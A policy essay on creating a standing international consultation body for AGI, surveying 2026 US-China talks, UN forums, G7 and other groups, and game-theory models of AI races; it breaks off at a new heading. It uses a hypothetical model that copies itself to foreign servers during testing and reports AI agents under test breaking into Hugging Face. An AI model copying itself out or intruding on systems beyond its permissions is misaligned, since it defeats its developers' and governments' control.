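# A Standing International Consultation Body for AGI: The Case for Continuous Talks Between Competing States

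## AGI, the race to build it, and what a standing consultation body is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. Companies and governments, chiefly in the United States and China, are competing to build it, and each side worries that if it is cautious, the other will take the lead. One proposed response is a standing consultation body, a permanent institution in which several governments, including rivals, talk continuously about what their AI developers are doing, warn each other of trouble and try to keep their rules from diverging.

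This definition of AGI comes from *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), which acknowledges that experts disagree about the term. Some avoid it, and others prefer "transformative AI". Definitions also differ on how broad a system's abilities must be and how much it must be able to do without supervision.

*Superintelligence* traditionally means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. The word gained a second use in September 2026, when the White House announced after a summit between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping that both countries would refer to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese text of the agreement uses "AI" wherever the American text uses "SI", as the quotations in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S.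 And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show. Readers of American documents from late 2026 therefore have to check whether the word refers to a hypothetical system or an ordinary chatbot. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

Vague terms are less of a problem for a consultation body than they would be for a law. Participants at a meeting on AGI risk, reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), argued that definitions based on test scores are a poor guide to strategic risk. They wanted governments to look instead at particular abilities, such as automating much of research and development, working alone for long periods, or changing a military outcome. Two governments can discuss whether a model has one of these abilities without agreeing on whether it is AGI.

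In December 2026 the leading models work as agents. People give them a goal, and they plan, use software tools and keep working, alone or in large teams. They often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Methods for keeping these models under control remain imperfect. Negele and colleagues closed their survey of the field in November 2025, when models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad but could not reliably run a small vending machine business. They thought AGI might plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, "or potentially earlier". Progress since then has made an earlier arrival more plausible.

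### Who is racing, and why governments call it a race

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest models that the public can use. Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, make the best models that anyone can download and run, which are some months behind the American ones. The American and Chinese governments both regard AI as a matter of national power. Berkowitz notes that Trump has said the main thing in the AI race is beating China. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the two countries the "two leading AI powers" in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators say Washington wanted talks because it fears Beijing is gaining the upper hand, and that further American controls will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency.

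An *AGI race* is a competition in which states or companies speed up AI development because they fear that a rival will get there first. More capable AI could raise a country's economic growth, shift the military balance and give its owner new means of coercion, and Negele and colleagues report that experts increasingly discuss all three possibilities. *Artificial General Intelligence*, a white paper by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues from a 2018 strategy meeting, compared the AGI race with the race to the Moon. Losing the space race hurt the loser's pride and, in some respects, its military position, but the loser of an AGI race might suffer a catastrophe or believe that one was coming. The closer one competitor comes to AGI, therefore, the stronger the reasons for others to stop it.

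Karl Mueller argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), that stability depends on what leaders expect AGI to do, regardless of what it can actually do. A government may attack because it wrongly thinks its rival is a month from a decisive weapon. In the same collection, Miles Brundage worries about AI companies, which already cut corners on safety and security to keep up.

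"Race" may still be too simple a word. The contributors to that collection do not share one definition of it, and its editors point to an article that counts five races between the United States and China alone. Panellists at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting warned against picturing a simple or symmetric contest, because American firms stress breakthroughs at the frontier while China stresses spreading AI through the economy under its "AI Plus" programme. If they are right, the two governments may fear different things, and neither can find out what the other fears without asking.

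### Four conditions

A standing consultation body is permanent, has more than two member states, keeps its members in contact between meetings, and obliges them to consult one another. The council of NATO, the military alliance of North American and European states, meets all four conditions and is the best working model of such a body. But it makes this kind of body look more promising than it would be for AGI, because NATO's members are allies with a common enemy, while the members of an AGI body would include each other's main rivals.

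A hypothetical case helps show what each condition is for. In November, officials in Country A learn that a model located there can copy itself to servers abroad. It has done so only in a test. The company that built it wants to release it in January.

Suppose first that there is no permanent body when Country A makes its discovery in November. Even with many summits that year, officials would have to work out from scratch whom to call and what to tell them, because the delegations would have gone home months earlier. In roughly six weeks of summer 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), the G7 leaders met AI executives at Évian in France, the United Nations convened all 193 of its members in Geneva, and its telecommunication agency held its own conference. NATO also began without a permanent council. Its members promised in 1949 to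 consult one another, but they made the council permanent, with a secretary general and an international staff, only in 1952, as NATO's *The consultation process and Article 4* (2025) recounts.

With only two members, the body would just be a private line between them. The United States and China agreed on one for AI incidents in September 2026 and were still developing it in November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). A line between two governments is quicker to set up and easier to keep confidential. But Country A's model could copy itself to any country with poorly guarded servers, and most of those countries would not be on the line. A third member can also raise the matter when the other two are not talking to each other.

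The third condition, contact between meetings, differs from permanence, because an organisation can own a building and employ a secretariat while its members see each other twice a year. NATO's members keep permanent delegations in Brussels, and their officials and experts meet daily in committees, so governments often know one another's views before a formal session begins. The U.S. Department of State's *Telegram from the Delegation at the North Atlantic Council Ministerial Meeting* records the reason American diplomats gave the council for this in the late 1950s, which was that a consultative body has to do its work mainly before events call for action, since afterwards there may be no time to consult. In the invented case, experts who had spent the year comparing their tests for self-copying could ask Country A useful questions within the hour, while experts who had never met would spend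 the first day finding out what the test was.

The remaining element of a standing consultation body is the duty to consult. Under Article 4 of NATO's founding treaty, the members consult "whenever, in the opinion of any of them", a member's security is threatened. One worried member can therefore start a consultation, and the others cannot rule the subject out. Members invoked the article nine times between 1949 and September 2025. Without such a duty, Country A could decide that a laboratory result concerns no one else and release the model in January without breaking a promise.

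A duty to consult is still fairly weak. When NATO's council adopted a resolution on political consultation in 1954, John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State, supported it on the understanding that consultation would stay "within the bounds of common sense", and held that in a sudden emergency acting mattered more than discussing. A state with a lead in AI would have strong reason to make the same reservation. In 1956 Britain and France, which both had the duty, the delegations and the permanent council, went to war over the Suez Canal without telling Washington. According to NATO's own account, the shock of the quarrel that followed led the alliance to consult in practice as it had promised. The four conditions therefore make consultation possible and expected, but they do not ensure that it happens when a government has strong reasons to keep a secret.

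### What consultation is not

The clearest statement of what consultation requires of a government also dates from 1956, in a report to NATO by a committee of three foreign ministers on cooperation outside the military field. They wrote that consultation means discussing problems together while policy is still taking shape, "before national positions become fixed". Exchanging information is necessary but not enough, and neither is telling the council about decisions a government has already made. Ideally the members reach a common decision, but at the least, none of them acts without knowing what the others think.

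For Country A, this requirement mostly affects when it decides. It would have to bring its finding to the other members, answer their questions and hear their objections before deciding for itself about the January release. An earlier NATO committee had said explicitly in 1951 that each government keeps full freedom to decide its own policy.

*Notification* requires much less. A state tells others about an event or plan but has no duty to discuss it with them. The standard example is the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), which states adopted five months after the Chernobyl disaster. After an accident that could spread radioactive material across a border, the state concerned must "forthwith" tell the countries at risk what happened, when and where. It must then supply further details, such as the known or assumed cause and the expected course of the release.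 Each party names a contact point available around the clock.

The nuclear convention applies once a release has occurred or is likely to occur. For lesser accidents, it merely allows states to notify. If AI had a treaty on the same pattern, Country A could argue that a copy made in a test is not an accident and that there is nothing to report. Article 6 of the convention does contain a small duty to consult, which requires the notifying state to respond promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable, when an affected state asks for consultations. Only affected states can invoke that duty, and it begins only after the notifying state has supplied its information about the accident, by which time Country A's model would be on other people's servers.

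*Negotiating a treaty* differs from consultation mainly in that it is supposed to end. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews many proposals for such agreements and adds its own treaty. Country A has no obligations while diplomats are still negotiating. Once a treaty is in force, Country A must do what the text requires. This is a much firmer obligation than a duty to talk, but the text may not help with a problem the drafters never considered, such as models that copy themselves. Consultation can take up a problem that nobody foresaw, but it cannot oblige any country to solve it.

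*Regulation by an international agency* would take the decision away from Country A. Christoph (2024), in *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)*, proposes a United Nations institution to regulate the development of AGI, with the International Atomic Energy Agency among its models. An agency with real regulatory powers could order the company to keep its model off the market, and Country A would have to enforce the order. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, go further and propose that a single international institution develop advanced AI, with a moratorium for everyone else. No company in Country A could then have lawfully built the model. They do not address whether governments could agree to this.

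*Verification* means that outsiders check whether a state or company does what it says. If Country A declared that it had cut the model off from the internet, inspectors would come and check. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain that states would resist because civilian and military uses of AI are so entangled, and often so alike, that inspectors would need to see a country's military and economic secrets. A consultation body avoids this problem because it inspects nothing, but the other members then have only Country A's word. They might reasonably doubt it even if they thought Country A was honest, because a developer's assurance that its system is safe is hard to prove, as Duettmann and colleagues point out.

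In practice these arrangements overlap. A consultation body could receive notifications, and its members could use it to prepare a treaty or design inspections. It differs from the other arrangements because it obliges members to discuss a matter while the decision is still open.

### What the members would talk about

Proposals for such a body give it three functions, which the invented case illustrates. The first is sharing information. Country A tells the others what its model can do and how it found out, so that they can test their own. The second is managing crises. If copies of the model turn up in three countries, somebody has to decide who shuts down which servers and reassure governments that this is an accident, not an attack. The third is bringing national rules into line. If Country A makes companies test for self-copying before release and its neighbour does not, only Country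 A's companies bear the cost of testing, and fear of that disadvantage drives the race.

### How the idea grew

At a strategy meeting in 2017, the Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit, discussed a "global leadership council on AI safety", which Sam Altman of OpenAI and others had proposed. Participants noted that the council's resolutions would have no force without an efficient way to make decisions and reasons for states to comply. For the 2018 meeting, on AGI and the great powers, Duettmann and colleagues recommended starting early with concrete, low-stakes issues, so that precedents and working relationships would exist when the stakes rose. They thought such plans should be in place five to ten years before any struggle over AGI. Scientists from China and the West later took up the theme in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Their *Consensus Statement on AI Safety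 as a Global Public Good*, published in 2024, called for an international body as a first coordination mechanism. It would ensure that states register models, disclose information about them and set tripwires, and would add verification over time. The World Economic Forum then set up an expert council on AGI, co-chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Akiko Murakami, the head of Japan's AI safety institute. The World Economic Forum's *Global Future Council on Artificial General Intelligence* lists a first paper, on global risks and international coordination, in October 2025 and four more between April and July 2026, including one on how countries can collaborate while they compete. The council is a think tank with a limited term, and governments do not use it to consult one another.

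"Continuous consultation" thus describes a family of proposals, not a single agreed plan. The Global AI Treaty Organisation proposed in Tech Policy Press' *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* is similar. Its members would commit to transparency and cooperation within a narrow scope, with a system for signalling AGI development and a mechanism for responding to crises. But it would also set basic safety requirements, which makes it partly a regulator. Many other proposals are less similar. The Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* describes a book that assesses five models of global governance and 40 regulations and guardrails. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva security policy centre GCSP, makes a historical argument against the grander designs. It argues that states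 almost never begin with a comprehensive regime for a new technology. In civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance, they began with narrow, practical steps to reduce risk, and the larger institutions grew from there.

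## How far existing talks and institutions amount to continuous consultation

The GCSP piece argues that large institutions grow out of narrow practical steps. If so, the beginnings of a consultation body may already exist. Governments talked about AI a great deal in 2026. Some of their arrangements include both the United States and China but have almost no formal structure, while others are better organised, or plan to be, but leave out one of the two. No arrangement yet meets all four conditions: permanence, more than two member states, contact between meetings, and a duty to consult.

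### The United States and China

American and Chinese officials first held talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to them. The American delegation came from the White House and the State Department, and a foreign ministry official led the Chinese one. By their own accounts, the Americans raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their industry. That November, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva group did not meet again before Biden left office.

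The next attempt came two years after Geneva, when Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Former American officials argued that safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This helps explain why a government that wants to win the race would talk, but it also gives the Chinese side a good reason to disclose little.

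At detailed talks in Manhattan on 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Bessent wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" and presented the idea as a communication channel rather than a treaty. The Chinese side confirmed that the delegations had discussed AI but did not publicly respond to the proposal.

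China's commerce ministry described this meeting as the two countries' first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent led for the United States and Vice Premier He Lifeng for China, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (*商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). So in a little over two years, responsibility for AI talks had passed from diplomats and security officials to the people who negotiate tariffs. A permanent body would have kept some of the same staff, or at least their records, throughout.

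Putting AI under the trade talks means the AI dialogue could rely on an existing working relationship, since the September session was the eighth round of those talks. But it also exposes the dialogue to trade disputes. The two governments spent much of 2025 retaliating against each other. The current tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). If it collapses, Bessent and He would have to keep talking about AI during a renewed trade conflict.

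The talks also leave out a large part of the rivalry. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that they excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Stanciuc observes that these controls are what Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. Excluding them may have kept the talks alive. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again and limited Chinese access to computing power rented from data centres abroad, and three days later Trump and Xi still discussed AI. But chip controls are the most direct way the United States slows its rival. Under a duty to consult like NATO's, Beijing could have raised them even though the United States had ruled them out at the start.

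#### What the September summit produced

Trump and Xi settled the outline in Washington a few days after the Manhattan talks. Their governments set up a Super Intelligence Dialogue, which the Chinese call the AI Dialogue, "to exchange views on risks and benefits". The next exchange is due by November. They also agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. Separately, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

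The alert channel's usefulness will depend on what the two governments have promised to send through it, and they have published almost nothing about that. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. Berkowitz adds that it is unclear what notifications each side would give the other. Suppose that Country A, whose model copied itself to outside servers during a test, were the United States. Its officials could reasonably decide that a laboratory result is not a national security event and tell Beijing nothing. If they did send an alert, nobody has said whether Chinese officials could ask questions, how soon the Americans would have to answer, or whether the company would have to delay the release in the meantime. As it stands, the channel lets each government decide when to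 notify the other and does not provide for consultation.

A standing consultation body might grow out of the US-China dialogue, but neither government appears to want the dialogue to become a larger institution. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, welcomed the talks but warned that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. Chinese officials have a different reason for keeping the dialogue limited. When a journalist asked whether it would be enough to govern AI worldwide, a foreign ministry spokesperson answered that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The dialogue therefore looks unlikely to add a third member for now.

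#### Bessent's plans and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest public account of the dialogue's purpose in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also said that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

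The exchange on testing is the most promising item here. Specialists who compare methods before a release are talking while a government can still change its mind, as the 1956 NATO report recommended. But it is much easier to explain how one tests a model than to disclose what the test found. The Americans could fully describe a test for self-copying without disclosing that one of their own models had failed it.

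Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The Chinese government's account, as China Money Network summarises it, includes a pledge of more cooperation on AI and an action plan for a stable relationship. Bessent reported the most specific result the next day, when he told CNBC that both leaders had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is hard to tell how much further because Bessent spoke in the same interview of "any" military decision and then of "major military actions". The difference could cover most of what armed forces do with AI from day to day. Neither government has explained how the understanding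 will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

The evidence for a broader result is thinner. The news aggregator BigGo Finance reports in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said they had talked about superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into exactly what the word means. If the report is right, Trump's position had shifted somewhat since September, when he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists AI chips and export controls among the big disputes that remained.

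Bessent and He lead the talks, but as of early December the two governments had not named the people who would staff the alert channel around the clock, or said which ministries they would come from. They also had not defined what would trigger an alert or what would happen after one. It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November exchange as a separate meeting or whether the two sides count the Shenzhen conversation as that exchange. The next obvious occasion for talks is mid-December, when Trump and Xi should meet for the fourth time in 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami.

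Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". A friendship between two leaders is a poor foundation for an institution, which has to work when other people are in charge. But Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis mechanisms in the September results suggested an effort to make the stability more durable. There is evidence for this view on trade. Greer said in September that a Board of Trade, which the leaders had agreed on in principle only in May, was already operational, and Bessent has announced a Board of Investment on similar lines. The two governments can evidently set up joint bodies within months when they want to, but so far they have not done so for AI.

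### The United Nations

The United Nations meets the membership condition more fully than any other organisation, though it has difficulties in other areas. In 2024 its members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a declaration on digital policy. The General Assembly then created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum that first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Brookings describes it as the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 member states, along with companies, academics and civil society. The programme covered the opportunities of AI, the gap between rich and poor countries, safety, and human rights and oversight.

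The second session will take place in New York in May 2027, ten months after the first. Both meetings are short, and the mandate expires after the second unless the General Assembly renews it. There was more contact before Geneva than these dates suggest. Six months of preparation drew more than 1,500 written submissions, which were among the more informative results. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help for countries to develop and use AI themselves) first, while most other groups put safety first. The American government sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

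Specialists who discussed the session at a Brookings meeting later that month were mildly encouraged. Several saw it as the first real chance for governments of poorer countries to shape how the world governs AI, while others found the discussion abstract. Either way, Country A would not bring its awkward test result to the Dialogue, because most of the other delegations would have come to talk about computing power and training, and the next session might be most of a year away.

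The General Assembly also created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which works more steadily. Its 40 members come from all regions of the world and serve a three-year term. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. In its first annual report, presented in Geneva, the panel estimated that the United States has about 75 per cent and China about 15 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. It also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind.

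These figures matter for consultation because governments that start from different facts tend to spend their meetings arguing about them. A panel of scientists can settle some of those arguments in advance. But the co-chairs chose not to recommend any policy, saying this would politicise the evidence, and governments do not sit on the panel. The panel also warned that by the time evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act, and AI abilities are improving so fast that a yearly report describes models companies have already replaced. The panel will publish shorter papers between the annual reports, on the environment, child safety and how well governance measures work.

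#### The Security Council and the Bridgetown summit

The Brookings participants doubted that the General Assembly's September meetings would produce much unless the United States and China first cooperated on particular problems. Representatives of the Security Council did hold a high-level meeting on 23 September with people who build or study AI, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way of reporting one. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted fast systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for governments and technical experts to share information about emerging threats. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed common tests for loss of control and a notification system for incidents that affect global security.

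In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Clement Delangue's company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Delangue later asked for rules requiring companies to share the full record of what an agent did. The break-in also shows why the definition of an incident matters. It crossed from one company's systems into another's and involved unreleased models. It is unclear whether it would have counted as an incident under the channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on two months later.

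The four speakers agreed on a good deal, even though two of them run competing laboratories. Nearly all of their agreement concerned notification and common standards. In Xinhua's account, none of them asked for a requirement that governments discuss a matter before deciding on it, which is the hardest part of a consultation body to obtain.

The Security Council comes closer to a standing consultation body than anything governments have designed for AI. The UN Charter requires it to be able to function continuously, and each of its fifteen members must have a representative at headquarters at all times. Any UN member may bring it a situation that could endanger peace. However, the Council takes up a subject only if nine members agree, whereas in NATO one is enough. No state has to tell the Council what its own laboratories have found. Any of the five permanent members can veto a substantive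 decision, so the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, could each stop the Council from acting on the cases that concern them most. The Council would be a natural place to take an AI crisis that already threatened peace, but it is much less suited to regular talks about test results months earlier.

At the close of a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year and to set up independent oversight, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. He also called on countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses, so that each would not have to face the same dangers alone. Including near misses would cover Country A's laboratory result, which a treaty modelled on the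 nuclear accident convention could miss.

The timetable is awkward because a year from the Bridgetown summit runs to November 2027, six months after the last session in the Global Dialogue's present mandate. Guterres also leaves office on 31 December 2026, so someone else will have to persuade the member states. The summit's declaration, the Bridgetown Call to Action, mostly urges governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in poorer countries. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said participants had also called for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

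### Smaller groups

Smaller groups can move faster, usually by leaving out the countries they would find hardest to agree with. In 2023, for example, the G7, seven large industrial democracies that meet with the European Union, started the Hiroshima AI Process under Japan's presidency. It produced a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI, and then a framework under which the companies publish answers to questions about how they manage risks. G7 officials updated the framework in May 2026. G7 leaders adopted nine declarations at the Évian summit the following month, but Brookings notes that none of the leaders' texts mentioned the Hiroshima process.

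That silence suggests that the work officials continue between summits has little influence on the leaders, though it doesn't mean the process has ended. The G7 has no charter or secretariat, and a different member sets the agenda each year. The United States, which has asked the G20 not to govern AI, takes over the presidency in 2027. But G7 officials know one another well and stay in touch throughout the year, and at Évian the leaders did discuss sharing information about AI incidents. If China were a member, the G7 would come fairly close to meeting the third condition. The Hiroshima framework itself isn't consultation, because companies give the information to the public and governments don't have to discuss it with each other.

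France went further on 9 November with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries signed, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have models tested by outsiders "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

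Including companies is sensible because the first people to notice a dangerous ability in a model will normally work for its developer. OpenAI could in principle warn France directly, without waiting for the US government to decide whether the matter concerned national security. But the US government can legally restrict what American companies disclose abroad, and neither it nor Google has made any promise. The Paris Call also creates no body where signers could discuss an alert.

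According to a journalist's question to the Chinese foreign ministry on 16 November, the United States had signed a declaration on AI with nine other countries. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, replied that AI is the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles around it. The Chinese news outlet 界面 reported the exchange in *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026). The United States also leads Pax Silica, a partnership to secure the supply of chips, AI infrastructure and rare earths, which had 24 signatories by the summer of 2026.

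Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Xi Jinping promoted it at that year's Asia-Pacific summit, whose leaders' session the United States skipped. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations at the same conference, mostly in the developing world, which would fit if China is the twenty-ninth signatory. Most AI proposals don't get as far as a signed agreement, but in August Brookings still described the organisation as proposed, with a tentative headquarters in Shanghai. There is no sign yet that its members consult one another through it.

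The Chinese organisation might one day meet more of the conditions than any of its Western counterparts, because it is meant to have members and a headquarters. Its members' obligations are less clear. The specialists at the Brookings meeting noted that no Western country and few African ones had joined, and they described it as more about appearances than commitments. China presents it mainly as a way to help other countries build their own AI, which may be valuable to them but is a different purpose from warning a rival about a dangerous model.

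Several of the same specialists worried that Pax Silica and the Chinese organisation would together harden the division of AI governance into two camps. If each camp develops its own definition of an incident and its own reporting habits, officials in a consultation body will have more to reconcile when they meet. But two organised groups could also find it easier to talk than dozens of separate governments. The Brookings participants leaned towards the more pessimistic view, and they agreed that American engagement would improve the chances of any multilateral forum.

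### The results side by side

Besides the four conditions, the table has a column showing whether the United States and China both take part, since a body missing one of them could do little about a race between them. The table also includes the network of government AI safety institutes, whose specialists compare methods of testing models. Some entries are judgements, especially those for the alert channel and the Chinese organisation, which depend heavily on plans that governments have not published.

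| Arrangement | Permanent? | More than two states? | Contact between meetings? | Duty to consult? | United States and China both inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Dialogue and alert channel | Not yet; no standing staff announced | No | Planned, through the channel | None published | Yes |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | No; one more session in its mandate | Yes, 193 | Some, mostly written submissions | No | Yes |
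| UN Scientific Panel on AI | No; three-year term | No; 40 experts, not states | Yes, among the experts | No | Governments do not sit on it |
| UN Security Council | Yes, but not designed for AI | Yes, 15 | Yes | No | Yes |
| G7 and Hiroshima process | Partly; yearly summits, no secretariat | Yes, 7 | Yes, among officials | No | United States only |
| Paris Call | No | Yes, 6, plus ten companies | Shared alerts promised | No | Neither |
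| World AI Cooperation Organization | Intended | Yes, 29 signatories | No sign of it yet | None reported | China only |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Partly; an informal network | Yes | Yes, among technical staff | No | United States only |

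## What kind of race it is, and which part of it talking can change

None of these arrangements obliges Washington and Beijing to consult each other. Whether a duty to consult would slow an AGI race much depends on why each government is racing. Talks might persuade a government to stop if it is racing only because it expects its rival to, but reassurance won't stop a government that would rather win alone than have both sides hold back.

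### A two-state example

Suppose two states must each choose between developing AI carefully and racing. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for a state, counting both its position against its rival and the danger of an accident.

| | The other state is careful | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state is careful | 4 | 0 |
| This state races | 3 or 5 | 2 |

The important entry, what a state gets by racing against a careful rival, has two values. In the first case it is 3. If a state thinks its rival will be careful with probability p, care is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Care is the better choice when 4p is greater than p + 2, that is, when p is greater than two-thirds.

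Game theorists call this a *trust dilemma*. Both states prefer mutual caution to any other outcome, but a state that is only 60 per cent sure that its rival will be cautious will race anyway, and so will a rival with the same doubt. If diplomats could raise that confidence to 70 per cent on both sides, both states would choose caution, even though their interests would not have changed.

If the lone racer gets 5, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 3p + 2, which is always more than the 4p from holding back. Even a state certain that its rival will hold back gets 5 by racing and only 4 by holding back too. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*. Both states race and end up with 2 when they could have had 4. Reassurance alone doesn't change this, because each state does better by racing whatever it expects the other to do.

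Talks can still help in a prisoner's dilemma, but only if they change the payoffs, which shared evidence might do. Suppose a state that races alone gets 5 if its AI stays under control and 0 otherwise. If scientists from both countries persuaded their governments that a racer has a 40 per cent chance of losing control, the expected payoff from racing alone would fall from 5 to 3, and the payoff when both race would fall from 2 to 1.2. Being careful would be the better choice once a state was about 55 per cent sure that its rival would be careful too.

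A bargain might also change the race. In *The IAEA Solution*, a model published by the research organisation GovAI, a country that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The leader gives up much more in this bargain than it would by attending meetings.

No government has a table like this one, and officials in the same capital may disagree about which number belongs in it.

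### How rivals trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competitors would give up to finish first. Several teams, which could be companies or countries, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team starts with a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

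Each team values building a successful AI at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level s by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also makes disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which are one in n with n teams. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en), though s cannot exceed 1. With full enmity (e = 1) and µ = 2, two teams both choose complete safety, while five teams each choose s = 0.4, which makes the chance of disaster 60 per cent.

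In the same two-team race, the risk of disaster surprisingly rises as the teams learn more about capabilities. It is zero when neither team knows any capability, one-third when each knows only its own, and five-twelfths, or about 42 per cent, when each knows both. A team that knows only its own capability takes fewer safety precautions if it is weak, so the risk is highest when both teams are weak. Once both capabilities are public, a close race is dangerous even between two strong teams. The leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity e, so with full enmity a leader that is ahead by 0.2 accepts an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

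This is awkward for a consultation body, because its members would learn about one another's progress. But if the talks also halved enmity, e, the risk with public knowledge would fall from 42 to 23 per cent, which is lower than the 33 per cent the two teams faced as secretive enemies. (Friendlier teams that kept their secrets would do slightly better, at 19 per cent.) Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between nations, and they note that coordination might allow teams to agree on more safety than they would choose separately. Their model does not include such agreements, since each team chooses only once and cannot make its restraint conditional on anyone else's.

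### What changes when luck matters

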